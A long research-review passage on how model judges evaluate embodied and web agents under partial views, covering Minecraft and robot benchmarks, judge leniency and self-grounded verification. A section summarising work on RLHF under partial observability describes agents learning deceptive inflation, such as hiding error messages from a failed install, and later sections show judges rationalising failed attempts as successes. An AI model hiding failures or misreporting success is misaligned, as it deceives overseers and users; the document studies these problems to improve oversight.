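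Side effects are hard to detect from a list of block types. If an agent tramples ten of sixty wheat plants on its way to making bread, the list includes "wheat" both before and after. The evidence that the agent made bread is excellent, so a judge that looks only for the requested result will report success and miss the damage.

### Tasks that change nothing

About 50 of the 216 MineNPC-Task subtasks only require the agent to find or check something. If the agent does this correctly, the state diff contains little besides its movements. The judge has to assess the agent's answer, which it can't verify without an independent view of what the agent looked at.

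*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks of this kind in simulated houses. In 125 of its 1,000 tasks, the agent must look at an object and report its state, such as whether it is open or switched on. A script then compares the report with the simulator's hidden state. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 72% of these tasks and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90%. A judge that saw only the final reports could not have identified the wrong ones.

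Sometimes the agent's next action supplies the missing evidence. In Minecraft, a wheat crop yields wheat if it is ripe and only seeds if it isn't, so if an agent reports that a crop is ripe and then gets only seeds from harvesting it, the report was wrong. A judge that has to give its verdict before the harvest can't use this evidence.

The agent in these simulated houses receives only first-person images, but the script that scores it has access to the full state. MineNPC-Task limits both its agent and its judge to what is available inside the game. Limiting the agent prevents cheating. One reason to limit the judge too is that nobody may have access to the full state on an ordinary game server. Another is that the judge sends suggestions to the agent, so a judge that had the locations of all the iron could reveal them. A benchmark could avoid such leaks by using a judge with limited evidence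 during play and a separate script with full access to calculate the final score.

### What happens between two snapshots

A state diff contains only net changes. If the agent gains m of an item and loses k, the diff shows m − k, which many combinations of m and k can produce. If an agent gives a player four cobblestones and then mines four more on the way back, the diff shows zero. A judge that relies on the inventory will mark the delivery as a failure, although the player has the stones.

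Some events leave no net change. For example, one MineNPC-Task subtask is "Punch the player." A punch is over in an instant, the damage can heal within seconds, and the snapshot records the agent's health, not the player's. Unless the camera or chat happens to show it, a punch that lands and one that misses produce the same evidence.

The gap between snapshots matters less when the end state is very unlikely to have come about any other way. Another request is for the agent to turn stripped oak logs into planks and then into stairs. The planks are gone by the second snapshot, but if the agent has fewer logs and the right number of new stairs, it almost certainly made planks in between. Someone could have given it the stairs and taken the logs, but that is unlikely.

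Taking snapshots more often narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and it gives the judge more to read. An event log, which records each block broken, item picked up and tool used, would be better for most of the claims in the table. Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge that their released logs emphasise evidence from the end state. Their software did log events during execution and record the screen, so some of the missing information existed but wasn't given to the judge.

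### Why a missing item is weak evidence

"Walk around and pick up all harvested wheat" succeeds only if no loose wheat remains. If the list of nearby entities includes wheat, the agent has missed some. If it doesn't, the agent may have collected everything, or wheat may remain that the list doesn't cover.

The limits of a list of nearby objects depend on the software that produces it. One plugin for Mineflayer, a library for Minecraft bots, searches no more than 64 blocks away by default (npm, *mineflayer plugin which gives bots a function to find the nearest block*). The search code in Azalea, another such library, skips any chunk (a section of the map) that isn't loaded (*find blocks.rs*). A judge that sees only the results can't tell a skipped chunk from one with no matching blocks, because neither adds anything to the results.

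Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the list, that some wheat remains, and let m be the probability that the list omits wheat that is really there. If the list never includes wheat that doesn't exist, then

P(wheat remains | none listed) = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that wheat remains before the judge sees the list. If the list would miss remaining wheat 40% of the time, an empty list lowers that probability to 29%. If it would miss wheat only 2% of the time, the probability falls to 2%. An empty list can therefore be good evidence that no wheat remains, but only when the judge knows that the search covered the whole field. A designer could record the range of each search and any chunks it skipped alongside the results.

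Even if a complete search finds no loose wheat, the agent may not have collected it all. Loose items in Minecraft normally disappear after five minutes, so the agent may have been too slow. The judge would need to know how much wheat there was to begin with.

### Unclear criteria and missing evidence

Even a complete recording of the world would not settle some disputes about a verdict. The MineNPC-Task subtasks for "Build a pyramid from sand (5×5 base)" include layers of 5×5, 4×4, 3×3 and 2×2 blocks with a single block on top, 55 blocks in all. But a 4×4 layer can't be centered on a 5×5 one, and many players would expect each layer to step in by one block on every side, which gives layers of 5×5, 3×3 and 1×1, or 35 blocks. If the agent builds the smaller pyramid, the judge could have the position of every block and still be unable to determine whether the player will be happy.

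The cobblestone example assumed that success clearly meant the player ending up with the stones. But Minecraft players usually hand things over by throwing them on the ground for the other person to pick up, and the same list of requests includes "Drop 5 cobblestones in front of player." An agent that throws four stones at the player's feet has arguably given them to the player. If all 30 failures were like that, all 100 attempts succeeded under this reading, and the lowest possible error rate falls from 30% to zero without any new evidence.

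A useful test is whether everyone involved would agree on the verdict if they could see the entire world state and history. If they would, the judge lacks evidence, and the solution is another field, a better camera angle or an event log. If they would still disagree, the criterion is unclear and somebody has to decide what the request means, preferably before the agent starts. MineNPC-Task's agent can ask the player a question in advance, but the question is about missing details, such as a search radius, and could easily fail to reveal an unclear idea of what counts as a pyramid.

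One way to solve both problems is to rewrite the criterion to fit the evidence. "Harvest 5 wheat" becomes "the inventory contains five more wheat than before", which a judge can settle almost perfectly. This is often sensible, but it changes the task. An agent that takes five wheat out of the player's own chest now passes, and the success rate measures how often agents acquire wheat rather than how often they harvest it.

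### What an agent learns from an evaluator with a partial view

The same limits affect training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of the state. In this method, people choose between pairs of attempts, and training pushes the agent towards the kind they prefer. The paper's evaluator is a person, and its examples involve software agents that type commands, not embodied ones. But the mathematics applies to any evaluator that forms a belief about what happened from limited observations and tends to prefer the attempt it believes was better. People fit this description only roughly, and the same may be true of a model judge.

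Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing the evidence. Suppose a delivery of cobblestones is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the evaluator knows the odds. Then G_obs is 0.7 for all 100 attempts, so the evaluator overestimates each failure by 0.7 and underestimates each success by 0.3. Let O be an agent's average overestimate across all its attempts and U its average underestimate. Then

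average G_obs = average G + O − U.

Training maximises average G_obs, since the evaluator can only reward what it believes. Suppose the trained agent does not have the highest average G, and the agent that does has a lower average G_obs. The trained agent's average O − U must then be larger, so it has a larger O, a smaller U or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where a given history always leaves the same evidence. They call the increase in O deceptive inflation, because the agent gains approval by looking better than it is. They call the decrease in U overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to get its good work noticed.

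In one of their examples of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install some software and can suppress the error messages. When the log contains no message about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, the agent does best by hiding its errors. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing messages, the agent is driven to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. A Minecraft agent would be doing much the same if it circled a finished wall to show the camera every side while the player waited.

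Scoring the evidence more cleverly can't always fix this, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. In a version with cobblestones, the agent can keep the stones, throw them into long grass, or hand them to the player, and the evidence shows only whether it still has them. Throwing them away always leaves the agent without stones. Handing them over nearly always does, but occasionally the player wanders off and the agent is left holding them. If "no stones" earns more reward than "still has stones", throwing them away earns the most reward on average. If it earns less, keeping them does. No reward based on this evidence makes handing them over the agent's best choice, even though that is what the player wants.

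Lang and colleagues also consider a training system with an exact model of how the evaluator's beliefs depend on the evidence. This helps, but the evaluator's choices may reveal only the average value of the histories the evaluator can't tell apart. Suppose the evidence leads a player to assign a probability of 0.7 to a delivery and 0.3 to stones on the ground. A player who values a delivery at 1 and stones on the ground at 0 rates the evidence at 0.7. So does a player who values a delivery at 0.4 and stones on the ground at 1.4, since 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.7. If the two outcomes only ever leave this evidence, the system can't distinguish between the two players, even though the second would prefer the stones on the ground. In four small simulated tests, taking the evaluator's partial view into account led to the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those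 three results to luck.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators don't form beliefs about entire histories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes an evaluator's belief as a set of features that seem present to some degree. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded it. If the training system had information about what these people believed, it could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

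Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity about what the evaluator wants disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. For the cobblestones, it might be enough to include some attempts where the player visibly has the stones and others where they are plainly on the ground. The training system could then learn that the player cares about receiving the stones, but to reward the right attempts, it would still have to determine which ones delivered them.

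## Does a judge notice when the decisive evidence is missing?

When the evidence fits both a success and a failure, any verdict of success or failure is partly a guess, and a judge is most useful when it reports that it can't tell. In their survey of robot judges, Liang and colleagues tested whether judges do this, using RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark in which some of the cameras miss the part of the scene that shows whether the robot succeeded.

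The benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, such as wiping a table or putting books back on a shelf. It includes five types of robot, three with one arm and two with two arms, and up to three cameras recorded each attempt. The failures happened while the robots' control programs were running, and none were staged. Annotators marked each completion, failed attempt and loss, and software converted these marks into a running score of how much of the task was done.

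The annotators also labelled each video by whether its view shows enough to judge the task. They rated 715 views sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient, so 36% of the videos were rated less than sufficient. This label is separate from the score, so if a robot puts a cup on a shelf while its wrist camera points elsewhere, the cup still counts as being on the shelf.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges: 19 specialised ones, seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. Most of these can give a progress score, either alongside a verdict or instead of one, so the main test is whether a judge can tell if the task moved forward or backward from one second to the next. The general-purpose models took this test in two forms. In a pair query, the model receives two frames and must answer +1 or −1. In a sequence query,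 it receives one frame for each second of the video and scores each from 0 to 100.

Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes in the test were steps backward, so a program that always answered "forward" would be right 90% of the time. The study therefore uses macro-F1, which averages the scores for detecting forward and backward steps. The always-forward program gets 0.474. The best result from a single camera is 0.632, by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Half of the specialised judges score below the always-forward program.

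### Failures that look like progress

RRM-Bench-1K groups its hardest cases into four suites. In the Action–Effect suite, the robot makes the right movements without producing the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one video, a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant but doesn't water it, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine judges' scores for this video, and six of the judges, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

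In the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, the robot handles an object competently but breaks a condition in the instruction, for example by putting the object in the wrong basket. This was the hardest suite, and 19 of 26 judges did worse on it than the always-forward program. Across the benchmark, the true score fell 54 times after a robot put something in the wrong place. The general-purpose models detected 4% to 35% of these decreases in pair queries and at most 6% in sequence queries. They reported steps backward almost as often at other moments, so these detections are little evidence that the models responded to the mistake.

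The same models were much better at noticing drops. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress until the judge checks it against the instruction. An extra camera won't help the judge catch a wrong placement if the wrong basket is already in full view.

The Persistence/Reversal suite contains conditions that the robot achieves and then loses. In one video, a robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the whole shelf over, which takes the true score to zero. Scores from five of the nine judges fell to almost zero, but scores from two ended higher than before. Of two specialised judges, one version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68% of the moments at which a robot lost something it had achieved, and RoboReward detected none. These detection rates are rough because all 66 moments come from seven attempts.

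Final scores were often more reliable than the second-by-second ones. The Action–Effect and Constraint suites include 34 failed attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave only 6% of them a final score at least as high as that of the median completed attempt at the same task. Liang and colleagues also used its final scores to pick the most complete attempt at each task, and the picks were right 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Other judges were much worse; VLAC-8B, a specialised judge, gave scores that high to 72% of the same failures.

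### When the camera misses the decisive part

The Visibility suite tests how judges perform when the camera doesn't show enough. The benchmark pairs 347 videos that have a partial or insufficient view with videos of the same attempts from a camera with a sufficient view, so only the view differs. The worse view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of 26 judges, by as much as 0.129, though some of that loss is unavoidable.

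In 22 of the videos, the camera shows no evidence about the task. In pair queries on these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress at 55% to 99% of the moments when the hidden task state changed. Their macro-F1 was between 0.41 and 0.53, close to the 0.484 that the always-forward program got on the same videos without using the images.

In sequence queries, the general-purpose models gave these videos nearly constant scores and reported progress at no more than 7.2% of the moments. This is more sensible than reporting changes the videos don't show. But a constant score is also correct for a robot that is standing still, so a reader can't tell from it whether the camera was blocked or the robot was idle. The benchmark counts the constant score as an error because the task was progressing out of view. Liang and colleagues recommend scoring such videos separately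 and counting abstention or an unchanged score as correct.

The main finding from this suite is that none of the 27 judges can signal that the decisive view is missing. This is partly because the test prompt for pair queries requires the model to choose a direction even if the evidence is ambiguous, and doesn't allow it to abstain. The finding therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 can't recognise a useless view, and the constant scores suggest that they sometimes can. But the specialised judges also return a score for every query, so a developer who uses one as released will get a number whether or not the camera captured anything useful.

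### What a forced answer hides

In another video from the Visibility suite, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it again. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the bottle opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. A robot that never touched the drawer might also get 0.04. If a developer turned these scores into verdicts, the 0.04 would become an ordinary failure, with nothing to show that the judge hadn't seen the bottle opener go in.

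Forcing a judge to give a verdict also makes it hard to work out how to improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decisive evidence is visible in 70 of 100 attempts. One judge gets 95% of those right and guesses on the other 30, getting half of them right on average, for a total of 81.5 correct verdicts. A second judge with the same cameras could also average 81.5 by making mistakes throughout, even when the evidence is visible. The first judge needs another camera and the second needs a better model, but their accuracy doesn't show this. If both could answer "can't tell", and used the option properly, the difference would be obvious.

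### Adding an "unanswerable" option

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that do have such an option. Its benchmark gives a model a demonstration of a robot task, as key frames or written steps, and then a single image from partway through. The model must estimate how much of the task is done, from 0% to 100%, or answer "N/A" if the image doesn't fit the demonstration.

To create cases where "N/A" is correct, Zhang and colleagues swapped the main object in the written steps for a different one, or used image-editing software to recolour, replace, hide or remove an object in the picture. People checked the edited pictures and kept only 23.5% of them. Most of the 14 models gave a progress score anyway, so allowing "N/A" as an answer is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, ProgressLM-3B, which recognised these cases much more consistently.

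A model that is allowed to answer "N/A" may also do so on questions it could have answered. The table shows how often three models wrongly answered "N/A" when the demonstration consisted of images.

| Model | Image from the same camera angle as the demonstration | Image from a different angle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ProgressLM-3B | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.5% | 51.3% |

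InternVL3.5-38B, an openly released general-purpose model, was fairly good at detecting unanswerable cases, but it also rejected half of the answerable ones when the viewing angle changed. It seems to treat unfamiliar views as uninformative. Asking models to reason step by step helped most of them recognise unanswerable cases, but it could also make them reject more answerable ones. With step-by-step reasoning, one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rejected 52% of the answerable cases with image demonstrations, up from 28%.

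Liang and colleagues point out that ProgressLM's "N/A" means the picture doesn't match the demonstration, not that a view is missing. In one of its examples, the demonstration shows a robot stacking a blue block on a pink one, while the picture shows the robot holding a white block. "N/A" is a reasonable answer when the question is how far the demonstrated task has progressed. For a judge of success, though, a robot that ends the attempt holding the wrong block is good evidence of failure. In the drawer video, by contrast, everything in the wrist camera's picture fits the task, but the bottle opener isn't in it. Some of the pictures with hidden or removed objects are closer to this case, but ProgressLM wasn't among the 27 judges in the Visibility tests.

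### Three recurring errors

A judge can also misread a view that shows part of the evidence. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of the same name to watch a robot, write out what has changed since the last step, and score the robot's progress. They then reviewed 100 attempts by hand, covering their own judge and several others, and sorted the failures by their main error.

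| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't settle an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the pictures contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
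| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

A judge can miss brief events, such as a latch releasing or a gripper first touching an object. These events can fall between two queries to the judge, change very few pixels, or happen behind the gripper. The score then stays flat even though the robot has made progress.

Ambiguous states arise mostly in cluttered scenes, where only one camera angle may show whether the robot has grasped an object or pushed it all the way in. SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score then. This makes it harder for a robot to earn reward by exploiting the model's mistakes, but it also withholds reward from near misses that the robot needs to learn from. A low score is a poor way to record uncertainty because the training software treats it as evidence that the robot did badly.

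Errors of proximity and alignment occur when the gripper is next to a handle it hasn't pulled, or an object is lined up with a container but the robot hasn't let go. SOLE-R1 usually gave these cases moderate scores. The general-purpose models more often reported success, for example by taking a blocked view of an object as a sign that the robot had lifted it.

The percentages are shares of each judge's failures, so they don't show that GPT-5 misses fewer brief events than SOLE-R1. GPT-5 may miss just as many and make more errors of other kinds.

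### More frames and more cameras

The obvious remedy for missed events is to give the judge more frames. *RoboJev* reports that, on robots and laboratories outside its robot-specific training data, its judge had an AUROC of 0.776 with only the final frame and 0.890 with the usual ten frames and final views from other cameras. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Going from four frames to ten seems to matter much less. The AUROC of the model on which RoboJev is based rose from 0.880 to 0.900, but the wording of the prompt changed at the same time, so even that gain may not be due to the frames.

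A judge like this one takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts with ten frames, excluding video preparation, so adding frames is cheap. Ten frames spread over a 30-second attempt are more than three seconds apart, which is long enough for a latch to open unseen. Adding frames shortens those gaps, but it doesn't help if the gripper blocks the camera throughout the attempt.

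Extra cameras can help when the main view lacks the decisive evidence. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol three synchronised views of 205 clips, and its macro-F1 in pair queries rose from 0.635 with the main camera alone to 0.727 with all three. This was also better than a majority vote among its answers from each view separately, so the model was combining information across views. It gained almost as much on clips where each view was sufficient on its own, which suggests that extra cameras do more than fill in missing evidence.

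Robo-Dopamine provides more direct evidence about missing views. All four versions of its judge did better with an inadequate main view and two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra cameras, because the judge has three image slots and the single-camera test filled all three with the same image.

Three cameras produce three times as many images to process as one, and someone has to install and synchronise the cameras. The images also have to reach the judge in a form it can use. Flora-Rewarder, a specialised judge that received its views tiled into a single picture, gained nothing from the extra views. For judges that received each view as a separate image, changing which camera came first changed the answers more than rerunning the same input did.

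Some facts are hard to see from any camera angle. Navasardyan and colleagues gave judges whole videos or 32 frames, and none got above 0.60 balanced accuracy on assembly tasks where success depends on contact between parts. Cropping the picture to the region that decides the outcome raised their best judge's balanced accuracy across the whole benchmark by only about two percentage points. A torque sensor would probably be more useful than another camera for checking whether a bolt is tight.

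### Looking again, asking and abstaining

An agent can often collect the missing evidence itself. In Minecraft it may only have to turn around. The robot in the drawer video could reopen the drawer and point its wrist camera inside, although it would then have to close the drawer again and might disturb the contents. This second look could show whether the bottle opener is in the drawer, but not who put it there. Liang and colleagues list requesting a decisive view as a direction for research, but none of the judges they tested could do it, so no one has yet measured how much it would help.

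A person who is present may know both, but it is hard to get the system to call for help at the right time. One robot-training method in the survey, Reward-DAgger, uses the specialised judge Robometer to decide when to call for human help. Since Robometer can't report missing evidence, a blocked camera will trigger a call only if it also affects the judge's ordinary output.

Robot planners have a related weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether they recognise instructions they should question or decline. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of 6,069 instructions, and a version of Gemini Robotics-ER abstained on 16.5%. Deciding whether to start a task is different from judging whether it succeeded, so these rates may not carry over to judges. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model will ask for help without careful prompting or training.

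Questions also take up people's time. A judge that asked a person whenever its view was less than sufficient would do so for 36% of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K. Asking may not help if the person has only the same recording. The human labeller for *RoboJev* found 65 of 200 clips from the robotics community ambiguous.

If nobody can supply the evidence, the judge can still abstain. This only requires allowing a third answer, "can't tell", but the software that uses the verdict then needs a rule for handling it. The robot will redo finished work if that answer is treated as failure, and will build on mistakes if it is treated as success.

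Abstentions also make a benchmark score less precise. If a judge approves 50 of 100 attempts, rejects 30 and abstains on 20, the true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, even if all 80 verdicts are right. Leaving out the 20 abstentions and reporting 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, assumes that the robot succeeds as often out of sight as in view. A robot that often fumbles objects inside drawers, where the camera can't see, would score too high.

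## How often do judges pass failures, and how do they explain them away?

Andrade and colleagues found that the judges they tested approved failed attempts much more often than they rejected successful ones, a tendency they call agreement bias. Most of their evidence comes from agents that browse the web or use desktop software. The judges of these agents saw a screenshot and an action for every step, so a blocked camera can't explain the bias.

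### How lenient were the judges?

The attempts came from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on imitation shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at 47% of the web tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers, succeeded at 22% of the desktop tasks. Scripts determined whether each attempt had truly succeeded. On a separate set of web attempts that people had labelled, the corrected scripts' results matched the labels 98% of the time.

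The judge read the whole attempt, wrote out its reasoning, and chose "success", "partial success" or "failure". Partial success counted as failure, since the scripts detect only complete success. Andrade and colleagues tested 12 models this way. They ran two of the models both with and without "thinking" (a long stretch of reasoning before the answer), which gave 14 sets of results. The table shows seven of these sets.

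| Judge | TPR | TNR | Reported success rate minus true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.96 | 0.34 | +41 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.96 | 0.40 | +37 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.55 | +27 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.92 | 0.64 | +21 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | +19 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.44 | +33 points |
| GPT-5, thinking | 0.86 | 0.78 | +8 points |

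All 14 judges overstated the agents' success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 45% of the failures, and even GPT-5, the best of them, passed 22%. Ranking the judges by true positive rate alone would put them in almost the reverse order, because the most lenient ones pass nearly every success.

These figures describe the models of 2025 and depend on which failures the judges saw. Three of the judges had an average TNR of 0.89 on desktop attempts of more than 30 steps, but only 0.41 on attempts of ten steps or fewer. Agents that take more than 30 steps have usually lost their way, for example by opening one irrelevant program after another, and their failure is obvious. A short attempt that gets only one detail wrong is much harder to catch. A test set full of obvious failures therefore makes a judge look better than it is, and this should apply to robots as well as to web agents.

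### Rewording the question and taking a vote

Andrade and colleagues tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including numerical scores, lists of true-or-false statements, and versions with the options reworded or reordered. The answers clustered at the favourable end almost regardless of the prompt.

The number of options did matter. When the judge could answer only "success" or "failure", its TNR fell from 0.47 to 0.36 on the web tasks and from 0.63 to 0.61 on the desktop tasks. Offering more than three options did not help further. "Partial success" seems to give the judge a mild way to report a flaw, and without it the judge labels many flawed attempts as successes. This matters because many embodied judges, including those in Voyager and Odyssey, can answer only true or false.

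Another common remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the most frequent answer. With eight answers per attempt, the TNR went from 0.47 to 0.48 on the web tasks and from 0.63 to 0.62 on the desktop tasks. Voting removes random errors, but it reinforces a bias that most of the answers share. If a judge answers "failure" 40% of the time when asked repeatedly about one failed attempt, the majority of nine independent answers will be "failure" only 27% of the time. If that 40% were 70%, the majority would be right 90% of the time. On the failed web attempts, a single answer was right 48% of the time on average, so voting could do little to help.

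Written criteria helped a little. With an evaluation prompt from earlier research, which explains what to check in each type of web task, the TNR rose to 0.53 but the TPR fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

### A rationalised success, step by step

In one of the web tasks, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on its packaging from a particular category. It searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart, and stopped. The attempt failed because the agent never compared prices or checked out.

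The judge approved the run in three sentences. It wrote first that the agent had added the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging, then that the product was in the right category and had the word on its packaging, and finally that the agent had completed "all necessary steps". It cited no price, because the agent never sorted or compared prices. The judge restated the conditions in the request as facts about the product in the cart. It also replaced "buy" with "add to the cart", which hid the fact that the agent never checked out.

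A rationalised success is a false positive backed by reasoning that explains the failure away. The prompt asks for the reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning isn't written to justify a verdict already on the page, but it still isn't an independent check. A reader can often spot a rationalised success by looking for an observation that supports each condition in the request.

Sometimes the judge mentions the flaw and approves the attempt anyway. Another agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket, and it too took the first search result. A judge with the written criteria pointed out that the agent had not compared prices and that its claim to have found the cheapest blanket was misleading. The judge still marked the attempt as a success because the user wanted the least expensive red blanket and the agent had put a red blanket in the cart.

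In the most extreme case, the task was to find the item with a Black Friday logo in its picture on a page of classified ads and give the most specific location in the posting. The agent's only action was to answer "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)". The judge's reasoning correctly notes that clicking on the item would lead to a page with the location, but then credits the agent with having taken the location from that page, which the agent had never visited.

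The answer happened to match the script's, so the verdict counts as correct in the statistics. The verdict on an agent that bought the first canvas print it found also counts as correct. The script passed the purchase, and the judge agreed on the false grounds that the agent had verified the requirements "at every step". A judge's error rate therefore doesn't measure how often its reasons are false. A system that uses those reasons to advise the agent, as Voyager does after a failure, has to check them separately.

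### An invented grasp

Models that judge robots give the same kind of explanation. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised in robotics, which scored each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

| Task | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper missed the handle, fell to the right of it, and left the drawer closed | 5 |
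| Pull the drawer out | The robot opened the drawer | 2 |
| Put a toy monkey on a yellow towel | The video ends with the gripper holding the monkey above the towel | 5 |

Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video in detail. Its description of the first video gets the scenery right, including a can labelled "Green Beans". But it also describes the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back, neither of which is clear in the video. They suggest that the model fills in a typical story of a robot opening a drawer from partial evidence. For the video with the toy monkey, it describes the robot lowering the toy onto the towel.

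The model's description of the successful attempt makes the opposite error. It ends with the gripper in front of the handle, "ready to grasp", and leaves out the opening of the drawer. A tendency to approve can't explain this false negative. The model seems to have missed the last few seconds, when a robot's success or failure usually becomes visible.

The descriptions came from a separate request, so they may not be the model's reasons for the scores. The description of the closed drawer is a reason for caution, because in it the robot drags the whole box by its handle, which would not open the drawer either.

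### Writing down what success looks like first

Andrade and colleagues suspected that their judge models contained the knowledge needed to reject the bad attempts but did not apply it. For example, a model asked how to buy the cheapest deodorant will list sorting by price and going to the checkout, but the same model approves an attempt in which the agent did neither.

Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judging into two requests. The model first receives only the task g and the opening screenshot e₀, and writes a general description k of how people accomplish such tasks:

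k = M(g, e₀)

In the second request, the model receives this description along with the full attempt and gives its verdict:

(v, r) = J(g, e, k)

The model writes the description k before it sees the attempt, so it can't tailor k to what the agent did. For the deodorant task, k included sorting by price, checking the packaging and completing the purchase. The judge then noted that the agent hadn't confirmed the word on the packaging or looked for the cheapest option, and labelled the attempt "partial success".

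Asking for the description and the verdict in separate requests matters more than the extra text. When one request asked for both, the TNR on the web tasks was 0.49, barely above the ordinary judge's 0.47. Splitting the same prompt into two requests raised it to 0.67, and a purpose-written first prompt raised it to 0.71. In a single request, models tend to write a description that fits the attempt they are judging.

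All 14 sets of results improved. GPT-4.1 mini's TNR rose the most, from 0.40 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.87.

These results suggest that the judges had knowledge they weren't using, because the second request contains no information from outside the model. Two other tests also suggest this. Giving the ordinary judge a web search tool did not help (its TNR was 0.44), so a lack of facts wasn't the problem. Descriptions by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worked almost as well as the judge's own.

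A list of steps helps the judge catch more failures partly by making it stricter, since the TPR usually fell. But the list also made the judge better at telling successes from failures. When the judge gave scores instead of verdicts, its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left the AUROC unchanged, because the attempts would have stayed in the same order.

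### Rejected successes

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two-step method lowered the true positive rate (the share of successes the judge accepts) from 0.94 to 0.88. In a batch of 100 attempts with 40 successes, roughly the proportion in the study, the method would catch about 13 more failures and reject about two more successes. Most people would accept that tradeoff, though not for every use.

Some of these rejections are arguably correct. The two-step judge rejected the canvas print that the script had passed, because nothing showed that it was the cheapest. Others are plain errors. In one task, the user would have accepted an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge demanded the cheapest option across both states. The agent, which had already finished the task correctly, couldn't find its way back to make the comparison and ran out of steps.

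On the web, a wrong rejection seldom does lasting harm. When the two-step judge supervised the web agent live, it wrongly rejected good work on 7.4% of the tasks. The agent still succeeded in the end on most of these (6.6% of all tasks), and the rejection turned a success into a failure on the other 0.8%. Wrong rejections may do more harm with robots, since a second try at hanging up a wrench can knock it to the floor.

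On open-ended tasks, a judge may also fail an agent for missing something the user never asked for. If a Minecraft player asks for a simple house with a roof, a model that first describes a typical house may well mention windows and a door, and then fail an open-fronted hut that the player would have liked. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran into this problem with web agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, they report that models asked to write success criteria often add requirements the user never stated, and they call these phantom criteria.

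Rosset and colleagues nevertheless arrived at the same separation. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies them in one request produces criteria that fit the agent's behaviour. For each criterion, the system selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole attempt, so that it doesn't overlook one decisive image among dozens. It marks some criteria as conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if the organic ones are sold out. A later pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.

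The Universal Verifier passed 1% to 8% of failures, while the earlier web judges WebVoyager and WebJudge passed at least 45% and 22%. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The new judge ran on GPT-5.2 and the older ones on GPT-4o and o4-mini, so better models may explain some of the difference. Rosset and colleagues credit the whole design and estimate that good criteria produced about half of the gain in agreement with people.

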